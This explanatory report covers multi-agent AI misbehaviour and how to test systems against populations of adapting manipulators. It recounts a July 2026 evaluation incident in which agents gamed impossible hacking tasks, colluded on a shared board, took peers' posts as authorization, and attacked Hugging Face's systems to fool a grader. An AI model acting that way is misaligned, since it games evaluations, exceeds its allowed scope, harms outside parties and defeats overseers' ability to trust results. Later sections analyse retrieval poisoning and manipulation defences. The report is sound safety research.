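### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation also faced impossible tasks, but nobody had suggested cheating to them. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR independently evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked on its investigation.

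The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the software in it can't be exploited in the intended way. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately. On July 8, one agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

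Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting the software. They could have passed by submitting it. But they had read in the benchmark's paper that a grader also checks whether the agent used the intended flaw, so they concluded that they would fail unless they fooled the grader or hid how they had got the flag.

Hundreds of the agents then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find out how the grader worked. METR puts the number at roughly 700, and Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, counts 684 attackers among the 1,206 agents in METR's published data, or 57 percent.

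That share probably understates how willing the agents were, because those who didn't attack had a median of only about 7 hours left when they first read the board, compared with 26 hours for the attackers. Of the 533 agents who had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took off, over 90 percent joined.

The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag.

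METR had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. The model classified 97 agents as wanting access to the grader or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident.

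Working together changed both what the agents tried and what they could do. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that could teach the group something useful. METR believes the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time. Testing one agent at a time would have missed these milestones.

The incident also happened in unusual conditions. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and they lacked the safeguards of its public products. In later tests, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

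### A threshold for attacking

Graber models the decision to attack as a mean field game, in which many interchangeable agents respond to the state of the whole population instead of to particular individuals.

Consider an agent that already has its flag, and let *π* be the probability it gives to the grader checking its methods. If the agent does nothing, it passes only if the grader doesn't check, so its chance of passing is 1 − *π*. Attacking has three effects:

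- At a rate *ψ*, the agent manages to fix its own record. This turns a fail into a pass if the grader checks, so it is worth *π*.
- At a rate *a*, the attack contributes to a general method that would help all *M* agents on the board. The agent gives this benefit a weight *ε* compared with its own, so it is worth *εaMπ*.
- At a rate *η*, the agent expects someone to detect it and shut it down. It then loses the 1 − *π* chance of passing that it already had.

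Attacking is worthwhile when the expected gains exceed the expected loss:

*π*(*ψ* + *εaM*) > (1 − *π*)*η*.

Solving for *π* gives the threshold

*π* > *η* / (*η* + *ψ* + *εaM*).

Graber proves that if *π* is no higher than this threshold when the board is at its fullest, no agent ever attacks.

To see how the threshold moves, suppose an attacker expects a 2 percent risk of detection and a 1 percent chance of fixing its own record each hour. Suppose also that each agent on the board adds 0.01 percentage points per hour to the value of attacking, through the general method.

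| Agents on the board | Belief needed to attack |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 67% |
| 200 | 40% |
| 600 | 22% |

An agent that is 50 percent sure the grader checks its methods wouldn't attack alone but would attack on a board with 200 others, so testing it alone would again give the wrong answer. The threshold falls because a general method would help more agents, which matters only if the agents care about each other's scores. If they cared only about their own, *ε* would be zero and the threshold would stay at 67 percent.

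This effect depends on how many agents are on the board, whether or not they attack. Extra attackers usually have the opposite effect in Graber's basic model, because they make it more likely that someone will soon find a general method that everybody can then use, which gives each agent more reason to wait. In the terms of "Theory: adapters who compete or coordinate", attackers are substitutes.

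That part of the model fits the transcripts poorly. Waiting for others to find the method is free-riding, and METR didn't notice agents trying to free-ride. Newcomers often joined an existing project without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task.

### Why hundreds joined at once

For 32 hours, about 22 percent of the agents on the board were attacking. Then, on July 11, the share rose to about 92 percent in roughly 13 hours. The rise looks like a bank run, in which each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw.

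Graber argues that it wasn't one. If it starts to rain on a crowded square, everyone may open an umbrella within a minute because of the rain, not because they are copying each other. On the message board, a series of discoveries about how to get further into Hugging Face's systems played the role of the rain. About a dozen agents made these discoveries, around a hundred reproduced and packaged them, and hundreds more responded.

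In the model, a discovery makes an attack more likely to succeed, which raises *ψ*. In the example with an almost empty board, if a discovery raises an agent's chance of fixing its own record from 1 to 6 percent per hour, the threshold drops from 67 to 25 percent. Adding 600 agents to the board would lower it by about as much.

Graber reached this explanation after simpler versions of the model failed. The basic version, in which all agents share the same belief about the grader, never produced the long period with a steady minority of attackers. It also had 309 agents starting to attack in a single hour, when the actual maximum was 100. Its error in predicting the cumulative share of attackers was 0.054, worse than the 0.043 of a plain S-shaped curve with no theory behind it.

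Graber reduced the error to 0.020 by letting beliefs vary between agents and taking the times of the discoveries from the record. In this version, the agents most convinced that the grader checks their methods attack first, and each discovery draws in less convinced agents. The error rose only to 0.021 when Graber removed all influence of the agents on one another. The version without influence matched five of the six features that Graber set out to explain and narrowly missed the sixth, the share of agents still attacking at the end.

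The data therefore support another version better than the one in which a crowded board lowers the threshold. Without mutual influence, *a* is zero and the formula no longer depends on population size.

This result calls for caution because Graber built the model after the incident and revised it several times to fit a single series of events. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs, so Graber could set the spread of beliefs to whatever fit best. The fit shows that the attackers' numbers needn't have driven the rise, but they may still have played a part.

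The number of attackers may also have affected when the discoveries came. All six came from agents who were already attacking, and Graber notes that they arrived about once per thousand hours of combined attacking time. If more attackers did lead to faster discoveries, those discoveries would in turn bring in more attackers. The pattern is loose, though, because the gaps between discoveries ranged from about 100 to 2,200 hours. When Graber let the attackers in the model generate a new capability themselves, it usually came too late to cause the surge, arriving a median of 11 hours after it.

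### Whether the two findings conflict

Agents in Vaid's experiments cheat because they have seen another agent cheat, while in Graber's preferred account the number of other attackers makes no difference. The two accounts are compatible because an agent can learn from one example without being influenced by how many others have followed it.

In Vaid's results, the first accepted cheat in the record raised cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model, while two more raised it by only another 4 to 10. A single discovery posted on the message board could have a similar effect on hundreds of agents.

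Cheating probably spreads faster when more agents can see an example of it. Each agent in Vaid's networks saw only six neighbours, so cheating took several rounds to spread. Everyone on the message board could read the same post, and hundreds could respond to it within hours.

The two accounts differ on whether agents treat other agents' behaviour as permission. Graber's agents weigh only what an attack can achieve and what they might lose by it. But one agent in METR's transcripts noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took this as authorization and went ahead. Other agents that read the same board refused to take part.

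Such cases show that peers influenced some agents, but not how many. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that found it may therefore have been easier to persuade than a typical agent. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding which agents saw a cheat, but the incident has no such comparison. Graber suggests checking whether agents that received assignments attacked earlier than similar agents that didn't, but the published data don't allow this check.

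Beliefs about the grader also seem to have opposite effects in the two settings. Vaid's agents cheated more when they learned that the grader would accept any code that passed. In Graber's model, agents who are certain that the grader won't check their methods never attack. The difference is in what the agents still needed. Vaid's agents were deciding whether to cheat at all, and a lax grader made that worthwhile. The agents on the message board had already cheated to get their flags, and they attacked because they expected a strict grader to catch them. If OpenAI had announced that it wouldn't check, it might have prevented the attack, but it would also have told every agent that a stolen flag was good enough. (Evaluation designs that avoid this choice come in "How to measure robustness against an adapting population".)

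### Critical mass and indirect tipping

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) argue in *Indirect tipping* that critical mass, a natural measure of robustness when agents influence one another, can be badly misleading. Critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that can change what everyone else does. By this measure, a population is fragile if 5 percent of its agents can overturn its habits and looks safe if it takes 40 percent.

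Researchers studied populations of language-model agents playing a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a list and try to match, using their memory of recent rounds. Eventually the whole population settles on one word. The researchers then added committed agents that always use a different word, and found how many it took to make the others switch. They tested small groups directly and used a mathematical model to predict the results for large ones.

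The critical mass depended on which word the population was using and which one the committed agents were promoting. In a population running on a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 percent could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63 percent. For one pair of words, the population switched in one direction without any committed agents, and no number of them could make it switch back. A population can therefore be very robust against a group promoting one word and have almost no resistance to a group promoting another.

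An attacker can use this by going through an intermediate word. Suppose that moving a population directly from *A* to *B* takes 55 percent of the agents, but moving it from *A* to *C* takes 20 percent and from *C* to *B* takes 25 percent. A single group that promotes *C* and then *B* needs only 25 percent of the agents. Even if each step requires a new group, the two groups total 45 percent. Someone who tested only the direct route would report that overturning *A* takes a majority.

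Such shortcuts are uncommon. Flint and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of the routes through one intermediate word had a lower total than the direct route, a smaller share than if the same thresholds were shuffled at random among the pairs of words. The calculation also favors the attacker by assuming that a word can't return once the population has abandoned it. But an attacker needs only one shortcut, and a tester who measures a single threshold won't know whether one exists.

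It isn't clear how far these results apply to cheating. The agents ran on fairly small open models. Also, a word in the naming game is useful only if others use it, whereas a cheat can help an agent even if nobody else uses it. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted example was often enough for a cheat to spread, so it would have been a mistake to look for a critical mass of cheaters.

The July incident suggests a similar problem with judging stability from the size of a minority. For 32 hours, about 22 percent of the agents on the board were attacking, and two discoveries in that period had no visible effect on the share. A day later, after another discovery, almost every agent on the board had joined. An observer during those 32 hours could reasonably have concluded that a minority of that size was too small to draw in the rest.

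## How to measure robustness against an adapting population

A population test uses the same threat model as a one-attacker test but adds a description of the other agents. Suppose a company wants to test a shopping assistant, a language model that reads four competing listings and recommends at most one to each user. In a one-attacker test, the tester rewrites one listing and counts how often the assistant recommends it. To test a population, she must also make several other choices.

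The tester has to decide which sellers can adapt (only those with inferior products, for example) and what each kind of edit costs them. She can measure these costs, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Kenya, or try several plausible values. How sellers adapt also depends on whether they can see the assistant's instructions, their rivals' pages, or only their own sales. If sellers can copy each other, the test needs at least two rounds, and usually many more. If the real assistant learns from users' clicks, the tester should retrain it between rounds, as often as the company would.

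The test should cover the whole system, including the search that finds the listings, because rewriting a page's text can help once a language model is reading the page but make the page less likely to be found. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, the 2026 survey of research on AI search optimization, reports an example from SAGEO Arena, a simulated search system with 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body text cut pages' presence in the top 20 search results by about 9 percent and their citations in the final answers by 6 percent.

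### Varying the share who manipulate

The survey recommends testing several adoption rates, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of documents manipulated. Economists call this a randomized saturation design. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) describes its two steps. Researchers first randomly assign a saturation, the share of members who will get the treatment, to each of several groups that don't affect one another, such as villages. They then pick those members at random within each group. In a test of the shopping assistant, each group is a set of competing listings and the treatment is manipulation.

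Here are some invented results for the assistant. The figures are percentages of users.

| Listings that manipulate | Recommended each manipulator | Recommended each honest listing | Got no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 25 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 of 4 | 26 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 of 4 | 20 | – | 20 |

Let *Y*(1, *p*) be the average result for a manipulator when a share *p* of the listings manipulate, and *Y*(0, *p*) the average result for an honest listing in the same market. Then

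direct effect = *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, *p*),

spillover effect = *Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0),

total effect = *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0).

The direct effect compares manipulators with their honest rivals, the spillover effect compares honest listings with what they would get if nobody manipulated, and the total effect is the sum of the two. The average effect on all listings, honest or not, is *p* times the total effect plus 1 − *p* times the spillover effect. (Terms vary. Baird and colleagues call this average the total causal effect, and others call it the overall effect.)

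| Listings that manipulate | Direct | Spillover | Total | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +20 | −5 | +15 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | +16 | −9 | +7 | −1 |
| 3 of 4 | +16 | −15 | +1 | −3 |
| 4 of 4 | – | – | −5 | −5 |

A tester who assumes only one seller manipulates would report that the seller gains 15 points. If all four sellers manipulate, each loses 5 points and a fifth of users get no recommendation, so extrapolating from the single-seller test would predict a gain instead of a loss.

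*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a real experiment that used the same five saturations. It offered young, educated job seekers in 235 French labour markets help with finding work. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of job seekers who didn't get the help. The programme had very little net benefit, which comparing job seekers within each labour market would not have shown.

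Multiplying the harm from one manipulator by the number of manipulators doesn't necessarily give a minimum for the harm they do together, either. Many studies of COVID-19 similarly assumed that the deaths vaccines prevented among vaccinated people were a minimum for the deaths prevented overall, since vaccination also protects others. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated epidemic to show that this assumption can fail, for example if the virus becomes deadlier over time.

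The five equally spaced saturations are a reasonable default but not always the most efficient choice. Baird and colleagues show that if researchers only want to know how steeply effects change with saturation, the best design uses two levels placed symmetrically around 50 percent. These are about 15 and 85 percent if results within a group are uncorrelated, and further apart if they are correlated. Researchers need at least three levels to tell whether the effect changes at a constant rate.

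Correlation within groups also limits how much a tester learns from each group. If listings in the same market always rise and fall together, a hundred listings in one market provide no more information than one. The survey therefore warns against treating every generated answer as an independent observation, which would make the results look more precise than they are.

### What to record

The survey lists five outcomes for experiments with many parties: individual gain, the quality of the information users get, concentration, the cost of optimizing, and quality once behaviour has settled. It also recommends looking separately at small publishers, large brands and public-interest sources. Testers should add the losses of honest parties, which the spillover effect measures.

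One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the sellers' squared shares of recommendations. In the example, it is 0.25 when nobody manipulates, rises to 0.28 with one manipulator, and returns to 0.25 when all four manipulate. A regulator who looked only at concentration would think the market had recovered.

Discarding missing answers can also hide the harm. Suppose a tester discards the fifth of users who got no recommendation. Each listing then gets 20 out of the remaining 80 percent, or a quarter of the recommendations, the same share as before. The survey recommends keeping empty answers and errors as results. They can be very common. In one set-up the survey describes, 57.8 percent of ChatGPT's repeated runs never searched the web.

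The number of recommendations doesn't show whether users got good ones. To find out, the tester needs a measure of product quality that sellers can't influence, such as laboratory tests of the cameras. She can then tell whether the manipulators displaced better products and whether users who got no recommendation were worse off than if they had got a bad one.

Evaluators should measure quality both after the first edits and after behaviour has settled. An average over adoption rates, like the area measure in C-SEO Bench, can't replace the later measurement, because the market may spend most of its time at one adoption rate.

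### Assigned adoption, simulated learning and computed equilibria

A saturation design shows what happens at each adoption rate but not which rate people would choose. It also assumes that the average result depends only on how many others manipulate, not on who they are, which is reasonable for four similar shops but much less so if one of them is Amazon.

A tester who can estimate the cost of manipulation can work out the equilibrium from the saturation results. In the example, the first seller to manipulate goes from 25 to 40, a gain of 15 points. The second goes from 20 to 32, a gain of 12, and the third and fourth gain 10 each. If manipulation costs each seller the equivalent of 5 points, all four will do it. If it costs the equivalent of 11, only two will.

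Here the direct effect would wrongly suggest that a third seller should manipulate. With two manipulators it is 16 points, more than the cost of 11. But her manipulation would also make the market worse for everyone, so she would get 26 points, not the 32 her rivals had been getting. She would gain only 10 points, less than the cost. In a market with thousands of sellers, the difference between the direct effect and the actual gain is tiny.

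Sellers who copy whoever is doing best would make this mistake. When manipulation costs 11, the two manipulators are left with 21 each and their honest rivals with 16 each, so a third seller copies the manipulators and ends up with 15. The fourth then compares her 10 with the others' 15 and copies them too, leaving all four with 9. A simulation of imitators would therefore end with four manipulators instead of the two in the computed equilibrium.

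Which forecast is better depends on how real sellers behave. A computed equilibrium assumes that the tester knows everyone's payoffs and that people find their best responses. If there are several equilibria, she also needs a reason to expect one in particular. A simulation of learning does not require equilibrium, but it assumes a particular way of learning. When language models play the sellers, it also assumes that real sellers behave like those models.

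Learners can also miss an attack that a planner would find. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) studies reputation scores for researchers on an open network, where an account's score is the lowest of several signals, such as citations and support from other fields. If all the signals start out equal, a trick that raises only some of them leaves the score unchanged, whereas it would raise an average. An attacker who learns by trial and error therefore sees no progress, and a simulation with such learners could make the lowest-signal rule look safe even if some combination of tricks raises all the signals at once.

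Prost calculates the worst case directly. It assumes that each trick has a fixed effect on each signal and a fixed cost. Prost proves that if some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the mix costs, the attacker's gain has no limit in the model. Otherwise, the net gain is at most the gap between the highest and lowest signals that the account would have honestly. In that case, an account with honest signals of 40 and 60 could gain at most 20 points.

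### Percentile scores and coalitions

Prost converts the signals to percentiles to make them comparable. Percentiles rank each account against the others, so an account's score depends on what everyone else does. An attacker can raise her own percentile by lowering a rival's, perhaps with an unfair review, and Prost acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover this.

Percentile cutoffs also weaken checks for suspicious behaviour when many accounts misbehave. Suppose a network of 1,000 accounts flags the 5 percent that spend the least time reading papers before reviewing them. If 20 accounts are bots that read nothing, the network flags all of them, along with 30 honest accounts. If 200 are bots, it still flags only 50 accounts, so at least 150 bots escape. A test with 20 bots would therefore show a detection rate of 100 percent, although the rate with 200 bots is at most 25 percent.

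Prost recommends adding an absolute limit. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, so a 7,000-word paper takes about half an hour, and a review that arrives after five minutes is suspicious even if many others arrive as quickly. But honest reviewers sometimes skim, and testers should count these false alarms as harm to honest parties. The lowest-signal rule does similar harm, because it ranks a good researcher in a small field by the few endorsements she gets from other fields.

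The 200 bots may all belong to one person, or to a group that has agreed to work together. Prost's model treats any coalition as a single decision-maker, which is cautious because it assumes perfect coordination, but it leaves out the effort of organizing. An equilibrium only rules out gains for someone who acts alone, so testers who look for equilibria can miss what a group could gain. The freelancers who put odd dashes in their résumés, for example, would gain a lot, but only if they acted together. To find such weaknesses, testers have to let groups of different sizes choose joint plans.

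### When one-attacker results carry over

Testers still need one-attacker tests to find manipulations to use in population tests. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that when there is no mathematical guarantee, stronger attacks provide stronger evidence of robustness. A population test that uses a weak manipulation shows only that the manipulation stays weak when everyone uses it. One-attacker tests also require far fewer resources, and they are easier to repeat because the result doesn't depend on what a population did in earlier rounds.

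Some classifiers do come with a guarantee. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a classifier *f* as *ε*-robust at an input *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within a distance *ε* of *x*.

They explain how to build classifiers for which a safe distance is easy to calculate. Suppose the classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest, and let *L* be a limit on how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input. Using ordinary straight-line distance for both, the decision can't change within a distance of

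(highest score − second-highest score) / (*L*√2).

If the two scores are 2.4 and 1.0 and *L* is 1, this distance is about 0.99. No attacker who stays within it can change the decision.

The guarantee also holds for any number of attackers if the system bases the decision about each person only on that person's input and its rule stays fixed. If a thousand applicants then each change their input within their own safe distance, every decision stays the same.

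A measured success rate, like that of the copied phishing trick, also carries over under these two conditions, but only if the people who use the trick resemble those in the test. The guarantee doesn't depend on this resemblance, but Brau and colleagues point out that it shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct, so it may cover a decision that wrongly rejects someone.

### Ranking and shared context

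In a ranking, each listing's position depends on the other listings' scores. Suppose a guarantee ensures that no allowed edit can raise a listing's score by more than 2 points, and an honest listing is 1 point ahead of each of 20 rivals. If one rival edits its listing, the honest listing can drop to second place. If all 20 do, it can drop to 21st, even though every score stays within the guaranteed limit.

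In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how much competition for places can mislead a comparison on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. They were testing a new algorithm for choosing which promoted videos to show, not studying manipulation, but they faced the same problem because videos scored by the new algorithm competed with videos scored by the old one. For eight days in 2024, they divided about a million videos, and the viewers, into three separate markets. One market used only the new algorithm, one used only the old one, and the third assigned half of the creators to each.

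In the mixed market, the videos on the new algorithm got 56 percent of the views. Comparing the two halves of that market suggested that the new algorithm significantly improved one measure of viewer engagement, but comparing the two unmixed markets showed that the algorithm significantly reduced that measure. The first comparison measures a direct effect, and the second measures an average effect on everyone. The two kinds of effect also have opposite signs in the invented example when two or three of the four sellers manipulate.

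Language models that read several passages before answering break the first condition in another way, because one passage can change how the model uses the rest. Guarantees for such systems cover a limited number of malicious passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) notes that the task only makes sense if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. A guarantee against two malicious passages may therefore be useless for an obscure question that only one honest passage answers.

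*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a language model answer the question once from each document. A second model checks which answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are all compatible. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues prove that this almost always removes every malicious document if there are many documents, at most a fifth are malicious and the second model rarely makes mistakes. If the second model never makes mistakes, the limit on malicious documents rises to just under half.

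The result also depends on whether the manipulators promote the same thing. Suppose three of ten documents are honest and agree with each other, and the other seven each promote a different product. If the second model makes no mistakes, the three honest documents are the largest compatible set, so the defence works. If the seven all promote the same product, they become the largest set and the defence fails. Testers should therefore include both manipulators with competing goals and manipulators with a shared goal. The defence also assumes that honest documents agree, which is more plausible for a question about a historical date than for one about the best camera.

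### Retraining and pooled discovery

Retraining breaks the second condition, because a system that learns from its users no longer has a fixed rule. Some guarantees still hold under retraining if attackers can change only a limited amount of the training data. For instance, a developer can split the data into 100 parts, train a classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. Each bad record affects only the classifier trained on it, so *T* bad records can affect at most *T* classifiers, as *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) explains. If the vote is 70 to 30, up to 19 bad records can't change the outcome, but 20 can produce a tie.

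Twenty people who each change their own record might threaten this system, even though a single attacker who can change only her own record does not. The limit applies to their combined changes, whether or not they know each other. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends such guarantees to language models, where they also hold only up to a limit on total changes. It is therefore important, when testing such a system, to estimate how many people will manipulate it between one retraining and the next.

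Retraining also makes experiments harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform whose recommender learns from all users' behaviour together. When treated users behave differently, the recommender may also change what it shows to untreated users. This makes the two groups more alike, so the difference between them understates the effect. In the Weixin experiment, by contrast, competition made the new algorithm look better than it was. If a system both ranks and retrains, a tester can't easily tell which way the comparison is biased.

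When users pool the exploits they discover, a guarantee still holds, but a measured success rate becomes unreliable. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds a working exploit. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, so she will probably report that the system is robust. If 10,000 users make one attempt each, somebody will almost certainly find one, and if they share it, everyone can use it. AI agents that copy exploits from one another can spread one within hours.

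### Practical obstacles

Each added listing doubles the number of possible combinations of manipulators and honest sellers, so four listings have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024. The survey suggests three to five wordings of each question and, as a starting point, seven or eight repetitions, because AI search engines often change their answers. Testing all 16 combinations with three wordings and seven repetitions requires 336 answers for a single set of listings. Testers with more listings will usually have to pick combinations at random.

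On a live platform, it's hard to find groups that don't affect one another. Zhan and colleagues created them by splitting the market, but they consider this impractical for routine use. Viewers see less relevant videos, creators reach fewer people, engineers have to maintain several versions of the platform, and each experiment has less data. A small market may also behave differently from the full one. As an alternative, they modelled how the algorithm chooses between competing videos and used the model to correct results from the mixed market. The corrected estimates were close to those from the separate markets for all three outcomes they tracked. However, the correction requires detailed data on which videos competed for each view, which outside testers rarely have.

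Simulations avoid these problems, but the AI agents in them may not stay in role. In one experiment, ten language-model agents used different forms of voting to decide how to invest shared resources over 30 rounds. The experimenters told some of the agents to waste the resources while appearing reasonable. These saboteurs tended to drift back towards cooperating, and the group's decisions broke down only when a very large share of the agents had been told to sabotage them. The group may have held up because the voting systems were robust or because the saboteurs didn't try very hard.

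To tell the difference, testers can check how many agents followed their instructions. If half the agents are told to sabotage the group and only 40 percent of those do, the real share of saboteurs is 20 percent. Baird and colleagues mention a similar problem in a field experiment that offered treatment to 80 percent of the households in its sample. The sample contained only a quarter of the neighbourhood, so the true saturation was also 20 percent.

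Another option is to give the attackers a fixed script, which keeps them hostile but stops them from adapting. Testers can also give agents an ordinary commercial goal, which is closer to what most real manipulators want. In WildRegistry, the websites' agents made results worse for users while trying only to get cited.
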